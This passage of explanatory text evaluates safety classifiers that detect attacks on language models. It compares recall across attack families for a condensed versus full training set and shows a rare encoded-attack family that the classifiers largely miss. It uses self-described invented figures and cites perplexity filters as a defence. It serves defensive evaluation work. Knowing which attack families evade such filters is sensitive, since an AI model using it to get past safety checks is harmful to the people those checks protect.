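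Each of the three classifiers flags 3 percent of ordinary safe traffic. The results below are invented averages over five seeds. The ranges in the fifth column cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts, and are calculated as if those prompts were independent.

| Measure and number of test prompts | Pool | Random 1,000 | Condensed 1,000 | Change from pool, in points | Limit | Result |
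|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, large family (2,000) | 98% | 97% | 97% | −1 (−2 to 0) | −10 | Pass |
| Recall, medium family (1,000) | 90% | 89% | 89% | −1 (−4 to +2) | −10 | Pass |
| Recall, rare family (200) | 60% | 6% | 38% | −22 (−32 to −12) | −10 | **Fail** |
| Recall, all attacks in the pool's mix | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.9% | −1 (−2 to 0) | −3 | Pass |
| Harmless encoded prompts flagged (400) | 6% | 3% | 7% | +1 (−2 to +4) | +5 | Pass |

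The condensed set easily passes on overall recall, but a random set scores nearly the same. Even if the rare family made up 5 percent of attacks in use, overall recall would fall by only about 2 points. The condensed set clearly fails on the rare family, because the whole range for that family lies beyond the limit. If the range had crossed the limit, the result would have been inconclusive, and the team would have needed more test prompts before accepting or rejecting the set.

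The next step is to read the 124 rare attacks the classifier missed. If most of them come from one template, the 30 training prompts may lack it. The team should also calculate the AUC for the rare family alone. A high value would mean many of the missed attacks score just below the threshold, and a slightly higher false-positive rate might recover them. A low value would mean the classifier hasn't learned to recognise these attacks.

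In that case the easiest fix is to include all 100 of the family's prompts, with 70 more harmless encoded ones to match, which brings the set to 1,140 prompts. The team then has to retest every family, because improving recall on one can lower it on another. When Tehabsim and colleagues added SAA-style attacks to MTK's reference bank for Llama 3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, but average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. With Mistral, recall on SAA didn't improve, and recall on the other families fell from 47 to about 10 percent.

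The classifier trained on the full pool, including all 100 prompts from the rare family, catches only 60 percent of that family's attacks, so restoring those prompts to the condensed set probably won't raise the catch rate much above 60 percent. To do better, the team needs new examples with different templates, or a separate check for this family. Such a check can be simple. In the same study, a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability caught every SAA attack on three of the four models at a false-positive rate of about 1 percent, although it caught an average of only 9 to 17 percent of attacks across all twelve families. For encoded attacks, a script could decode common encodings and pass the plain text to the classifier.

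After any of these changes, the final test needs rare attacks that the team hasn't used before, because it has read the old ones and used them to choose the fix. Until the classifier trained on the condensed set passes on this family of attacks, the one trained on the whole pool is better to deploy, since it runs at the same speed and catches more of them.
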